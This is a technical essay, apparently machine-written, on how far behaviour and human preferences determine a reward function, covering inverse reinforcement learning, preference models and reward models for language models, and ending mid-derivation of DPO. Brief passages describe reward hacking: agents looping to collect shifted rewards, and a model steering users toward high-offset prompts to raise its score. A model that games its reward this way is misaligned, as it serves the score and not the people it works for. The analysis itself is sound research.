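Kang claims that an anchor does not restrict which behaviour the model can fit. This also makes the anchor a proper normalization by Gao's definition, because it picks one member from each class. An analyst can use any anchor to rank policies in the observed environment or predict the effect of a fixed subsidy.

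Gao's remark applies when the analyst asks about something that varies within the class. Aguirregabiria and colleagues explain why this happens in dynamic models. An unknown level common to all options cancels out of every comparison when choices affect only the present. But when choices affect the future, the level attached to each state helps determine which states are worth reaching, and its influence changes with the transitions and the discount factor. An analyst who sets the scrap value to zero and then predicts the effect of a 10% cut in entry costs is therefore assuming that the scrap value really is zero. Other evidence can contradict that assumption, as the land prices did for the farms.

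An anchor can also become a restriction when the model already limits the rewards. In the entry model, assuming that costs don't vary with demand leaves only one free number. Setting the scrap value to zero fixes that number, and setting the fixed cost to zero as well would usually contradict the firm's behaviour. So whether an anchor is harmless depends on the rest of the model and on the question. I would not call one a "normalization" in a paper without saying which results it affects.

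### Bounds, and rewards for new environments

An analyst can report the whole range of answers that the class allows instead of picking one reward. Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues develop this approach for dynamic choice models in *Partial Identification and Inference for Dynamic Models and Counterfactuals*. When the answer is a single number, such as the average gain from a policy, the possible values form an interval, and solving two constrained optimization problems gives its ends. They applied the method to simulated firms and to the export decisions of Colombian manufacturers, and the ranges narrowed as they added assumptions.

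Without any assumptions, the range can be useless. In the two rooms with sticking doors, the class allows any chance of trying to leave A between 0 and 1. But if the analyst assumes that every reward is between −1 and 1, in units of the temperature, then the value of B minus the value of A must be between −0.36 and 1.75. This puts the chance of trying to leave A between 72% and 76%, and the chance of trying to leave B between 20% and 22%. The assumption excludes the baseline that gives staying a reward of 0, because its rewards for moving are far outside the limits of −1 and 1.

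Aguirregabiria and Suzuki suggest bounds for the entry model based on the signs of the costs. In the simulation above, requiring the entry cost, fixed cost and scrap value all to be at least zero limits c to between −9.5 and 110. This rules out a scrap value of zero, because the entry cost would be negative, but it still allows entry costs from 0 to 113.5. A 10% cut could then be worth between 0 and 11.35. The true scrap value is 10 and the true entry cost is 9, so an analyst who also assumed that a firm can't recover more on closing than it paid to enter would be wrong. No value of c satisfies that assumption and the other three requirements together, so the analyst would find out that one of them was wrong.

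Bounds are less convenient when someone needs a single reward, for example to train an agent in a new environment. Hao and colleagues' 2026 work on reward transfer deals with this use. A transferred reward still depends on the baseline used to infer it, so that baseline has to be at least approximately true of the agent, and computational convenience is a poor reason to choose it. In the sticking-door example, the analyst only needs the correct difference in value between the rooms, which is less demanding than knowing every reward.

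Writing rewards for the state the agent actually reaches, as potential shaping does, helps only if the analyst already knows which part of the reward belongs to the action and which to the arrival. As long as the door always opens, an agent that earns 11.57 for trying it behaves the same as one that earns 11.57 for arriving in B. When the door sticks, the first agent will keep trying, whereas the second earns nothing for a failed attempt.

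## What further evidence can fix

An analyst who keeps watching after the door begins to stick can tell whether the agent likes trying the door or arriving in B. A second record of the same agent under different conditions can narrow down the reward, because the reward has to belong to both records' equivalence classes.

### One reward observed twice

Suppose the first record comes from an agent with discount factor γ and transition matrices F_a, and the second from one with γ̃ and F̃_a. If we write policies and values as lists with one entry per state, the earlier formula for the reward applies to each record:

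r_a = log π_a + (I − γF_a)v and r_a = log π̃_a + (I − γ̃F̃_a)ṽ.

The reward is the same in both, so

(I − γF_a)v − (I − γ̃F̃_a)ṽ = log π̃_a − log π_a, for every action a.

With n states and k actions, this gives nk equations in 2n unknowns, the entries of v and ṽ. For 100 states and 10 actions, that is 1,000 equations in 200 unknowns. One degree of freedom always remains, because adding c to every entry of v and (1−γ)c/(1−γ̃) to every entry of ṽ raises every reward by (1−γ)c in both formulas, so the equations still hold.

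Cao and colleagues prove that if an additive constant is the only remaining freedom, then either no reward fits both records or the reward is known up to that constant. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this condition into a rank test. The matrix of coefficients has 2n columns, and its rank, the number of independent equations, must be 2n − 1. The test needs only the transitions and discount factors, so an analyst can run it before collecting any choices.

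The same equations decided whether a prediction depended on the baseline. When a prediction does depend on it, observing the outcome gives evidence about which baseline is right. Take the two rooms with γ = 0.9, where the agent leaves A 75% of the time and B 20% of the time, and suppose we can also watch it with a lower discount factor:

| Value of B minus value of A at γ = 0.9 | Leaves A at γ = 0.5 | Leaves B at γ = 0.5 | Leaves A at γ = 0.89 |
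|---|---|---|---|
| −11.63 (staying pays 0) | 99.7% | 0.2% | 77.2% |
| 0.08 (rewards sum to 0) | 74% | 21% | 75.0% |
| 0.98 (average reward is 0 in A and 1 in B) | 67% | 27% | 74.8% |
| 10 (B is worth 10 and A is worth 0) | 5% | 94% | 73.0% |

If the agent leaves A 67% of the time at γ = 0.5, then B is worth 0.98 more than A at γ = 0.9, which determines all four rewards up to a constant. At γ = 0.89, the second and third rows differ by only 0.2 percentage points, and detecting that difference would take roughly 200,000 observed choices in A.

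Cao and colleagues point out that the equations must be well conditioned, or small errors in the policies can become large errors in the values. Small errors in the transitions also matter, because they can change the rank of a matrix. Rolland and colleagues give a safety margin based on the matrix's second-smallest singular value, which measures how close the equations come to allowing another shift. For the two rooms, this singular value is 0.33 with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, and the test is reliable if the error in each transition matrix is below 0.18. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, the singular value is 0.007, and the error must be below 0.004.

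All of this assumes that the reward stays the same between the records. The analyst can partly check this, because in every row of the table the odds of leaving A multiplied by the odds of leaving B equal 0.75. Any other product would mean that no single reward fits both records. But suppose the second record comes from a less patient person who also gets 0.5 less from each step in B. The product is still 0.75, and the analyst would conclude that B is worth 1.61 more than A to the first person, when the true figure is 0.98. Two people who differ in patience may well differ in their tastes too, so I would trust one person observed under two conditions more than two people with different discount factors.

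### Environments too alike to help

Changing the transitions can work just as well as changing the discount factor. The sticking doors, for example, rule out every shift except an equal one in both rooms, so again only a constant is left undetermined. Removing an action doesn't help if the remaining actions still lead where they did.

Some differences between environments look substantial but leave most of the ambiguity. Suppose an agent gets a bonus of 5 for every action it takes in the sun. The bonus raises the reward for every action on a sunny day equally, and the agent can't affect the weather, so it makes the same choices with or without the bonus. This is true in both sunny and rainy climates, so comparing agents from the two can't show whether they enjoy sunshine.

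Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of experts in different environments can determine the reward up to a constant if the state includes an exogenous variable, meaning a part that evolves independently of the agent's actions and the rest of the state. Such variables are common in economics, where a small firm takes prices and demand as given.

If only the discount factor changes, the reward is determined up to a constant when the actions lead to sufficiently different places. The exact condition is that the expected value, at the next step, of every non-constant function of the state depends on the action. An environment fails this condition if its state includes the weather, because the agent's actions don't change tomorrow's forecast. In one-dimensional control problems with linear dynamics and a quadratic reward, Cao and colleagues find that any two different discount factors are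 enough.

These results are for softmax agents with a known temperature. For perfect maximisers, Cao and colleagues cite work by Amin and Singh in which observing the agent in several suitably chosen environments determines a state-only reward except for its level *and* its scale.

### Experiments with several experts

Cao and colleagues tested their theorem on a random environment with 10 states and 5 actions. Using the exact policy for γ = 0.95, they searched from six random starting points for a reward and a value function that reproduced it. The results matched the policy almost perfectly, but the rewards were wrong. When they added the exact policy for γ = 0.25, the search recovered the true reward up to a constant, with errors about ten times smaller.

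They didn't check whether their environment met the theorem's condition. Rolland and colleagues ran a similar test with 18 states and 5 actions, and the rank was the required 35 in all 100 random draws. Random transitions are a favourable case, since each action leads to a different mixture of states. A more structured example was a 10-by-10 grid in which the agent sometimes slips to a random neighbouring cell. Reducing the chance of a slip from 40% to 20% was enough to recover the reward up to a constant, and so was changing only the discount factor.

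They then added wind, which pushes the agent one cell in a random direction that it can't influence. As the theorem requires, the reward remained undetermined however many experts they used. But after four experts, each facing different odds for the wind's direction, further experts added nothing. Every reward that fitted all four gave the right policy for any other wind distribution, which is enough for training an agent for new winds. Rolland and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that the number four reflects the number of wind directions.

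The last test used a standard model of a firm that invests in capital while its productivity varies randomly. The model had 400 states, from 20 levels of capital and 20 of productivity, so the rank would have to be 799 to leave only one free number. With two environments that differed in how much productivity fluctuates, the rank was 552, which left 248 free numbers. Even so, all the remaining rewards gave the same policy in a third environment with much larger fluctuations.

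Restricting the reward to a weighted sum of three features (sales, capital after depreciation, and investment) determined it completely. Even the additive constant was fixed, because no weighted sum of these features equals a nonzero constant in every state. The true reward in the simulation had exactly this form, but an analyst of a real firm would have to assume that it did.

Both teams assume exact knowledge of the policies. Their experiments confirm the algebra but give little evidence about how many observations an analyst would need.

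### When the discount factor is unknown

An analyst usually has to guess the discount factor as well. Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu (2026) write in *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that most applied studies set it between 0.9 and 0.99, although studies that estimate it often find lower values. They calculate that the standard model has n + 1 fewer equations than unknowns, with one missing for each state, as before, and one for the discount factor.

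Restrictions from economic theory, for example that a payoff rises with market profitability, can narrow down what choices leave open. Restrictions that take the form of equations can narrow the discount factor to a few values, and sometimes determine the payoffs too, without an anchor action. Inequalities give a range for the discount factor. In Story County, Iowa, farmers planted corn after corn about 40% of the time. Assuming that payoffs rise with profitability put the discount factor for these fields between 0.681 and 0.848.

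That range lies entirely below the usual one. If the lower range is right, a study that assumed 0.95 for these farmers would attribute too much of their behaviour to the future and too little to the present. The result depends on the assumption about profitability and on a statistical model that sorts the fields into types the researchers can't observe.

### Rewards that depend on the state alone

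With only one record, an analyst can still narrow the class by requiring the reward to depend on the state alone. The reward formula must then give the same number for every action in a state, so for any two actions a and b,

log π(a|s) − log π(b|s) = γ( E[v(s')|s,a] − E[v(s')|s,b] ).

This gives n(k−1) equations in n unknowns. The equations never determine a constant, but in many problems they determine everything else. Rolland and colleagues point out that the condition for this is the same as for two discount factors in one environment, since both depend on whether the actions lead to different places.

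No state-only reward fits the choices in the two rooms, because the choices in A and B imply different gaps in value. If the agent left B 25% of the time instead of 20%, both gaps would be 1.22. The reward would then be 1.22 higher in B than in A, and only its overall level would be unknown.

A good fit doesn't show that the state-only restriction is true. Suppose B lies downhill from A. An agent that gets 10.99 for each walk down, loses 10.99 for each climb back, and gets nothing for staying in either room would also leave A 75% of the time and B 25%. Someone who assumed a state-only reward would fit its behaviour perfectly and conclude that it likes B. If attempts to move then began to fail half the time, with the same reward for trying, the agent would try to leave A 88% of the time, whereas the state-only reward predicts 73%.

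Even a true restriction on the reward may not be enough to determine it. Suppose an agent alternates between being in one of two day rooms and one of two night rooms. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, adding 9 to the reward in both day rooms and subtracting 10 from it in both night rooms changes none of the agent's choices, because the discounted changes over a day and the following night add up to 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0.

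Cao and colleagues give a condition on the transition graph that excludes such cases. Two states are linked if the agent can reach either in one step from the same state, or if a chain of such links connects them. Rooms A and B are linked, since the agent can go to either from A, but no day room is linked to a night room. If transitions are deterministic, a state-only reward is determined up to a constant exactly when all states are linked. With random transitions, the result also requires each state to have as many independent actions as possible next states.

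Fu, Luo and Levine stated a similar condition in 2018, when they introduced adversarial inverse reinforcement learning. Cao and colleagues object that this condition is imprecise about what the actions have to do and, on some readings, insufficient. For example, an agent with only one action reveals nothing about its reward, however well linked its states are.

The method trains a score of the form g(s) + γh(s') − h(s), where g is meant to be the reward and h the value. At the exact optimum, the whole score equals log π(a|s). Kang stresses that separating g from h is a further step, and it works only because g can't depend on the action. If it could, setting g to log π and h to zero would fit just as well.

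Random transitions cause a different problem. When the doors stick, an attempt to leave A can end in either room, so the score takes two values where log π(a|s) has one. The score can match log π(a|s) only if h is equal in both rooms. But then the score is the same for both actions and can't match an agent that prefers one of them, so the optimum that the argument relies on doesn't exist in this case.

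### A reward that stays the same until a deadline

Suppose the agent makes a fixed number of decisions, called the horizon, and then stops. Cao and colleagues show that if the reward can differ at each step, the analyst can still choose the value of every state at every step before the end, so the deadline doesn't fix the split between reward and value. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extend results on how far behaviour determines reward to fixed-horizon problems with continuous states and actions.

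If the reward is the same at every step, the approaching deadline works like a change of discount factor. An agent with one decision left cares about the immediate reward and any value the final state has. With two decisions left, it also cares about which state it will make the last decision in.

The agent in the earlier example gets 1 for staying in B and nothing otherwise, with γ = 0.9 and no value attached to where it finishes. With one decision left, it leaves A 50% of the time, since both actions there give no reward. With two left, it leaves 63.6% of the time. This raises the log odds of leaving by 0.56, which must be 0.9 times the difference between the rooms' values when one decision remains, so B is worth 0.62 more than A at that point. Together with the choices at the last step, this difference determines all four rewards up to a constant. The constant remains because every plan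 lasts equally long, so adding 1 to every reward raises all their totals by the same amount.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analysed this setting for deterministic transitions and a final value of zero. Cao and colleagues extend their result to random transitions and any known final value. The agent must be able to reach every state from its starting state in the same number of steps. The day and night rooms fail this condition too, because after an even number of steps the agent is always in the same kind of room it started in.

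For deterministic transitions, it is enough that the agent can stay in its starting state and that the horizon is at least one more than the number of steps to the farthest state. For the two rooms, this gives a horizon of two, as in the calculation above. If the agent cannot stay there, it needs a longer horizon and two round trips from its starting state whose lengths have no common factor other than one. Cao and colleagues give an example with three states and round trips of two and three steps, for which a horizon of seven is enough. Random transitions again require enough independent actions.

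The assumption fails if the agent gets tired or bored, because the analyst would then mistake a change in its reward for a response to the deadline. It also fails if the agent ignores the deadline. If the agent leaves A 75% of the time at every step, including the last, the analyst would conclude that it regards both rooms as equally valuable and would infer the log-probability reward plus a constant.

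In practice, the analyst also has to estimate each step's choices separately, from many short records instead of one long one, because the policy differs at each step.

### Episodes that can end

In each case so far, adding the same amount to every reward left behaviour unchanged. This doesn't hold if the agent can affect how long it collects rewards.

Suppose that at each step an agent either continues, for a reward of −1, or quits, for a reward of 0. Quitting ends the episode, and nothing after the end has any value. With γ = 0.9, the soft value of being in the game satisfies

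V = log( exp(−1 + 0.9V) + exp(0) ),

which gives V = 0.434. The agent continues with probability exp(−1 + 0.9 × 0.434 − 0.434), or about 0.35.

If we now add 2 to both rewards, continuing gives a reward of 1 and quitting gives 2. The soft value rises to just over 10, which is the discounted sum of receiving 1 at every step forever, and the agent continues with probability above 0.999. Adding the same amount to both rewards favors continuing because the agent collects the extra 2 at every step if it stays, but only once if it quits.

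The shift formula gives the correct adjustment. The end always has value zero, so c(end) = 0, and c denotes the shift for being in the game. Continuing leads back to the same state, so its reward changes by c − 0.9c = 0.1c. Quitting leads to the end, so its reward changes by c. Adding 2 to continuing therefore requires c = 20, which adds 20 to quitting. This 20 is the discounted total of receiving 2 at every step forever, so it compensates the agent for the bonuses it gives up by quitting. With rewards of 1 for continuing and 20 for quitting, the agent again continues with probability 0.35.

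One number is still free, as we expect from the general theorem for one state. The choices determine the reward for continuing minus a tenth of the reward for quitting, and this difference is −1 for every reward in the class, so the free number is no longer a uniform bonus.

Mistakes of this kind are easy to make. This agent's log-probability rewards are −1.04 for continuing and −0.43 for quitting. An analyst who centres them by adding 0.74 to both gets −0.30 and 0.30, and an agent trained on these would continue 64% of the time. The reward in the class whose two values sum to zero is −0.91 for continuing and 0.91 for quitting.

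Potential shaping likewise requires the potential of the end to be zero if nothing after it has value. Suppose a designer sets the potential to 0 during the game and 5 at the end. Quitting then earns an extra 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and the chance of continuing falls from 35% to 23%. When the agent can choose when to stop, the final potential acts as a reward for stopping. With a fixed deadline, a final potential that is equal in all states doesn't affect the agent's choices, because the agent collects it at the same time whatever it does.

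The same problem can bias imitation learning. In an adversarial method, a classifier estimates the probability D that an action came from the expert. If the imitator's reward is −log(1 − D), it is positive for any D between 0 and 1. When the classifier can't distinguish the imitator from the expert, D is one half and the reward is 0.69 per step. At γ = 0.9, an imitator that maximises its total discounted reward gets 0.69 for quitting at once and 6.93 for never quitting, even if the expert usually quits early. If the reward is log D instead, it is −0.69 per step and the imitator does best by quitting immediately. The classifier can learn to recognise an imitator that never quits, which counteracts the bias, but the bias returns whenever the imitation becomes good. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning uses log D − log(1 − D), which is zero when D is one half, so it doesn't reward or punish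 survival at that point.

The option to end an episode can also help the analyst identify the rewards. Observing behaviour at two discount factors leaves a constant undetermined in an endless task, but it fully determines the rewards in the quitting example. A shift that preserves behaviour at both γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.5 must change the reward for continuing by 0.1c = 0.5c̃ and the reward for quitting by c = c̃, so c and c̃ must both be zero. If the agent continues 35% of the time at γ = 0.9 and 31% at γ = 0.5, the rewards must be −1 for continuing and 0 for quitting.

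This precision depends on knowing the value after quitting, which may not be zero, since a worker who quits a job still has a life afterwards. Suppose the true rewards are −1 for continuing and 0 for quitting, but the value after quitting is 5, whatever the discount factor. An analyst who assumed that this value was zero would infer rewards of −1.25 for continuing and 2 for quitting. These rewards would fit both records exactly, because solving for two unknowns uses up both equations and leaves no data to test the assumption.

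## Preferences between stretches of behaviour

Another way to learn a reward is to show people two short clips of an agent's behaviour and ask which is better. An algorithm then fits a reward function to their answers. The inferred reward describes what the judge wants, so the agent in the clips can act at random. The usual model of the judge is the Bradley-Terry rule with one score per clip. The probability of preferring a clip is a logistic function of its score minus the other clip's score.

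The analyst has to assume what the score measures. Most researchers take it to be the sum of the rewards in the clip, or *partial return*. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) instead proposes *regret*, which measures how far each step falls short of the best one available. Preferences can reveal how to split reward from value if the judge adds up rewards, but not if the judge goes by regret.

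### Judges who add up rewards

Take a clip of n steps that passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, and shift the rewards by c as before. The terms in the middle cancel, as they did when we compared policies, so the clip's discounted total changes by

c(s₀) − γⁿc(sₙ).

A short clip keeps the last term, which vanishes on an endless path. If two clips have the same first state, last state and length, the shift adds the same amount to both scores and the judge's answers stay the same. Other pairs can reveal the shift. (This assumes that transitions are certain, or that the reward depends on the state the agent actually reaches. Otherwise the terms in the middle cancel only on average.)

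In the two rooms with γ = 0.9, the judge compares one step of staying in A with one step of moving from A to B. If both rooms have a value of 0, the reward is −1.39 for staying and −0.29 for moving, so the judge prefers moving 75% of the time. If B has a value of 10 instead, the reward for moving is −9.29, and the judge prefers staying more than 99.9% of the time. Agents with these two reward functions would behave identically, but judges with them would give opposite answers on this comparison about 75% of the time.

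The two judges would agree about clips with matching ends. Going from A to B and back still earns 0.90 more than staying in A twice, so both judges prefer it 71% of the time.

The judge's answers therefore supply the number that the agent's choices do not determine. The reward for moving out of A exceeds the reward for staying by 1.10 minus 0.9 times the gap in value between the rooms. For example, if the judge were evenly split between the two one-step clips, B would be worth 1.22 more than A.

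A constant added to every reward is harder to detect, because it adds the same total to all clips of the same length and so changes only comparisons between clips of different lengths. With both values at 0, a judge prefers one step of staying in A to two steps 78% of the time. Adding 1 to every reward lowers this to 59%.

Researchers often show people the pairs of clips that reveal least about shifts in the reward. Knox and colleagues assume that both clips always have the same length. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes comparisons between clips with the same start, goal and obstacles. If both clips reach the goal in the same number of steps, the choice of a judge who adds up rewards can't reveal any shift.

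### Judges who go by regret

Suppose every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal. One clip shows two steps towards the goal and another shows two steps away from it. Both have a partial return of −2, so a judge who adds up rewards would have no preference. The regret is 0 for the first clip and 4 for the second, because the agent in the second clip has wasted two steps and must take two more to undo them.

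The regret of a step is V(s) − Q(s,a), the negative of its advantage, so a clip's score is the sum of its advantages. Shifts leave advantages unchanged, so no comparison between clips can reveal a shift, whatever the clips' lengths and ends. In the two-room example, the advantages in room A are log 0.75 for moving and log 0.25 for staying, so the judge prefers moving 75% of the time, even if room B is worth 10. Knox and colleagues use the advantages of a perfect maximiser instead of a softmax agent, which would change the figure to 76%, and this figure would also be the same under every shift.

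When transitions are certain, the discounted advantages in a clip add up to its discounted rewards, plus γⁿV(sₙ), minus V(s₀). A judge who compares clips by their summed advantages therefore credits each clip with the value of its last state and deducts the value of its first. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) studies a model between summing rewards and summing advantages, in which the judge adds the value of the last state but doesn't deduct the value of the first.

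| What the judge adds up | Change in a clip's score under a shift | Pairs that can reveal the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards | c(s₀) − γⁿc(sₙ) | Those with different first states, last states or lengths |
| Rewards and the value of the last state | c(s₀) | Those with different first states |
| Advantages | 0 | None |

In Marklund and Van Roy's model, the value is whatever the judge *believes* it to be. In their example, a judge wants a robot to reach a treasure on the right of a grid and wrongly thinks that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, so the judge prefers a clip in which the robot goes left. An analyst who assumes regret and uses the correct map would infer that the judge likes the left side of the grid. Under their model, the analyst can attribute the preference to the mistaken belief and still recover the reward.

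They also show that their model recovers a suitable reward if the judge adds up rewards, since the inferred values can be equal. The reverse doesn't hold in general, because an analyst who assumes partial return can wrongly treat a judge's hopes for the future as present rewards. In chess, for instance, a judge who only wants to win may favour clips in which a player captures the queen.

### How much each kind of data leaves open

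*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* ranks sources of data by how much ambiguity they leave, assuming unlimited data and judges who add up discounted rewards. The main cases, from least to most ambiguous, are:

| Data | What remains free in the reward |
|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of clips of any length | Nothing, for transitions that can happen |
| Noisy comparisons of whole endless trajectories | Shifts with the same c in every starting state |
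| The policy of a softmax agent | All shifts, and redistribution among possible next states |
| The policy of a perfect maximiser | Every change that keeps the same best actions |

(In the second case, the rewards for transitions that the agent can never reach are also free.)

The first result relies on very flexible comparisons, including some with an empty clip. A judge would prefer a step with a reward of −1.39 to an empty clip 20% of the time, so the reward could be calculated directly from the judge's answers. But it is unclear what a person would mean by preferring a clip to nothing.

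Comparisons between whole trajectories rule out fewer shifts than they seem to. If all the trajectories start in room A, c can be any function, so the comparisons leave as many shifts possible as the agent's policy does. If some start in room B, c must be the same in both rooms, so it can only be a constant.

Comparisons rule out redistribution among next states because the judge sees where each action led. This matters when the environment changes. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* proves that if redistribution is allowed, the expected reward for an action whose transitions have changed can take any value.

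Noise in the answers is useful. Knox and colleagues describe a choice between a safe option that pays 0 and a gamble that wins some amount or loses 10 with equal chance. A perfectly consistent judge who adds up rewards ranks the winning clip first, the safe clip second and the losing clip last. This ranking is the same whether the win pays 9 or 11, so it can't show whether the gamble is worth taking, which depends on the win paying more than 10.

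In theory, a noisy judge's mistakes would reveal the reward for winning. At a temperature of 1, the judge would prefer the safe clip to the winning clip about once in 8,100 comparisons if the reward is 9, and about once in 59,900 if it is 11, but nobody is likely to collect enough answers to tell these rates apart. A judge who goes by regret would distinguish these cases immediately. If the reward is 11, this judge would prefer even the losing gamble to the safe option, and if it is 9, they would prefer the safe option even to the winning gamble.

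Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons identify the reward if judges go by regret, but not always if judges add up rewards. This is compatible with the ranking, which puts comparisons of summed rewards first, because the two results use different standards. Knox and colleagues count a reward as identified if it has the same optimal policies as the true one, so comparisons by regret can meet their standard without revealing the split between reward and value. They also restrict the comparisons to clips of equal length, allow judges who make no mistakes, and treat the discount factor as unknown. One-step clips, the usual model for comparing a language model's answers, can't reveal the discount factor if the judge looks only at the reward.

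### What people seem to judge

To find out which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues taught volunteers to drive a delivery van around a grid. Reaching the destination paid $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and each move cost a dollar or two, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. The volunteers then compared pairs of clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

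Guessing 50% every time predicts these answers with a loss of 0.69, where lower is better. The partial return model had a loss of 0.62 and the regret model had a loss of 0.57. Among pairs whose partial returns differed by the same small amount, people also tended to prefer the clip that improved the van's position more. This is good evidence that people look beyond the rewards in the clip, although the regret model still leaves a lot of their behaviour unexplained.

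Rewards learned from small samples of these answers led to near-optimal driving more often under the regret model than under the partial-return model. Both models always did well with larger samples. The researchers had collected a second batch of comparisons to help the partial-return model. Without that batch, it performed worse than random driving.

More recent experiments suggest that the answers also depend on how the researcher asks. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, used a similar delivery task and compared unguided volunteers with volunteers they steered towards one preference model. The unguided volunteers tended to follow regret. Showing people each clip's partial return or regret moved them towards that measure, in groups of about 40, and training people to calculate it had the same effect, in groups of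 10.

Changing only the question had a smaller effect. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved answers towards partial return, while asking which path reflected better decision-making had no statistically significant effect. Each of these groups had only nine people, so the second result is only weak evidence that the question made no difference.

Training people to follow the assumed model didn't always help. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained volunteers to judge stretches of behaviour by partial return, the sum of the rewards in each stretch. The volunteers did so, but the rewards learned from their answers performed poorly. The researchers attribute this to the ambiguity that partial return leaves.

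In these experiments, both stretches in each pair started in the same state, so that state's value cancelled out of the comparison. When transitions are certain, the results therefore can't distinguish regret from Marklund and Van Roy's model with correct beliefs. For such pairs, neither kind of judge can reveal a shift.

*Residual Reward Models* (2025) reports a smaller test with five volunteers. In some comparisons, most of them preferred the clip with the *lower* partial return, even though the screen displayed the totals. The paper's explanation is that behaviour with a high reward can look clumsy. The result counts against partial return but doesn't particularly support regret.

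*SP3O* (2026) reports that partial return is still the usual assumption, and proposes another model between it and regret. Many experiments also use simulated judges, and *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) still has them compare clips by their summed rewards. Because of Knox and colleagues' findings, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) has its simulated judges compare whole trajectories instead, though these comparisons give less information about which steps were good or bad.

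### When an advantage is used as a reward

If people's preferences follow regret but an analyst assumes they follow partial return, the algorithm learns an advantage function, which the analyst mistakes for a reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, find that this mistake often does little harm. The exact advantage is the true reward shifted by c = −V, so it has the same optimal policies. Using it as the reward can also speed up learning, because the best action in each state then has the highest immediate reward. In tests on 100 small grids, a standard algorithm learned faster from an estimated advantage than from the true reward.

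In an exact advantage function for a perfect maximiser, the best action in every state scores 0. Learning from comparisons between clips of equal length doesn't guarantee this, because adding a constant to every score leaves the comparisons unchanged. In the task with a reward of −1 per step, stepping away from the goal has an advantage of −2 and stepping back has an advantage of 0. If the algorithm adds 1.5 to every score, the loop's total rises from −2 to 1, and an agent that maximises its total score will go round forever instead of finishing.

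Knox and colleagues predicted that such loops would explain when using the advantage as a reward gives different results from picking the action with the highest advantage. In 1,080 runs on small grids, the two approaches performed differently in 75, and the prediction was right in 73 of them.

One remedy is to include clips that continue past the end of an episode, with zero reward for each extra step. These clips give the algorithm evidence about the constant. In the tests, they brought the highest score in each state closer to 0, though not all the way.

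Another remedy is to subtract the highest score in each state from all the scores there. This works if the scores are advantages, but Knox and colleagues advise against it because it can ruin the scores if they are true rewards. For example, if staying in B gives a reward of 1 and every other action gives 0, the subtraction changes the reward for staying in B to 0 and the reward for leaving B to −1. A perfect maximiser in A then has no reason to go to B.

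Even an exact advantage is a poor reward for a new environment. With log π(a|s) as the reward, the soft value is zero in every state under any transitions, so the agent's choice probabilities stay the same as long as its available actions do. If the doors between the rooms begin to stick, an agent trained on this reward will still try to leave A 75% of the time, even if the judge would now want it to stay.

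## Reward models trained on pairs of answers to the same prompt

To train a language model on human preferences, developers usually show people a prompt and two complete answers and ask which is better. A network called a reward model learns to score answers so that the Bradley-Terry rule predicts these choices. Under this rule, the probability that a person prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ for a prompt x is σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where r is the reward model's score and σ is the logistic function.

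Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt x, so adding any number f(x) to the scores of all answers to that prompt changes no prediction. Suppose a reward model gives scores of 2 and 1 to two answers to one prompt, and 10 and 9 to two answers to another. The gap is 1 in both cases, so the predicted chance of preferring the higher-scored answer is 73% in both. We can't tell from the scores which prompt got the better answers, and the two answers with scores of 10 and 9 could both be useless.

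This f(x), the prompt's *offset*, is the simplest form of the shift c(s). The prompt is the state, the whole answer is one action, and there is no next state. This case corresponds to the two rooms with γ = 0, where adding 5 to both rewards in A does not affect B.

When all the items belong to one pool, only one constant is free. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) removes it by making the scores sum to zero. A public league table that ranks chatbots by pairwise votes is one such pool, because a chain of comparisons connects any two chatbots. Reward-model data form a separate pool for each prompt, so 40,000 prompts leave 40,000 free constants.

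A reward model still returns a definite score for every answer, because one network handles all the prompts. The offset for each prompt depends on how training started and on which features of the prompt the network uses. Two networks can predict the comparisons equally well and have quite different offsets.

### Why the offset drops out of training

The next stage trains the language model to write answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving away from a reference model π_ref, usually the model as it was before this stage. For each prompt, the policy π should maximise

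Σ π(y|x) r(x,y) − β Σ π(y|x) log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ),

where both sums run over all possible answers. The second sum is the KL divergence, a measure of how far π has moved from π_ref, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

If we add f(x) to every score, the first sum rises by f(x) Σ π(y|x), which equals f(x) for every policy because the probabilities sum to 1. The penalty doesn't contain the scores, so it stays the same. Every policy therefore gains the same amount, and the best policy doesn't change. This holds even if the network is too small to represent the ideal policy and has to trade one prompt off against another, because the average over prompts also rises equally for every policy.

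The ideal policy has a formula that shows the same thing:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of the numerators over all answers. It is the softmax rule with β as the temperature and π_ref as a starting weight for each answer, so f(x) cancels as usual.

For example, let β = 1 and suppose the reference model writes the better answer to the first prompt 20% of the time and the worse one 80% of the time. With scores of 2 and 1, the ideal policy writes the better answer 40% of the time. With scores of 10 and 9, Z(x) rises from 3.65 to about 10,900, but the policy still writes the better answer 40% of the time.

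The argument assumes that the model can't influence which prompts it gets. In a conversation with several turns, the model's first answer becomes part of the next prompt. If training adds up the scores from all the turns, the model can raise its total by steering the user towards prompts with high offsets, even if its answers get no better.

### The reward that Direct Preference Optimization selects

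*Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO) uses this formula in reverse. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x).

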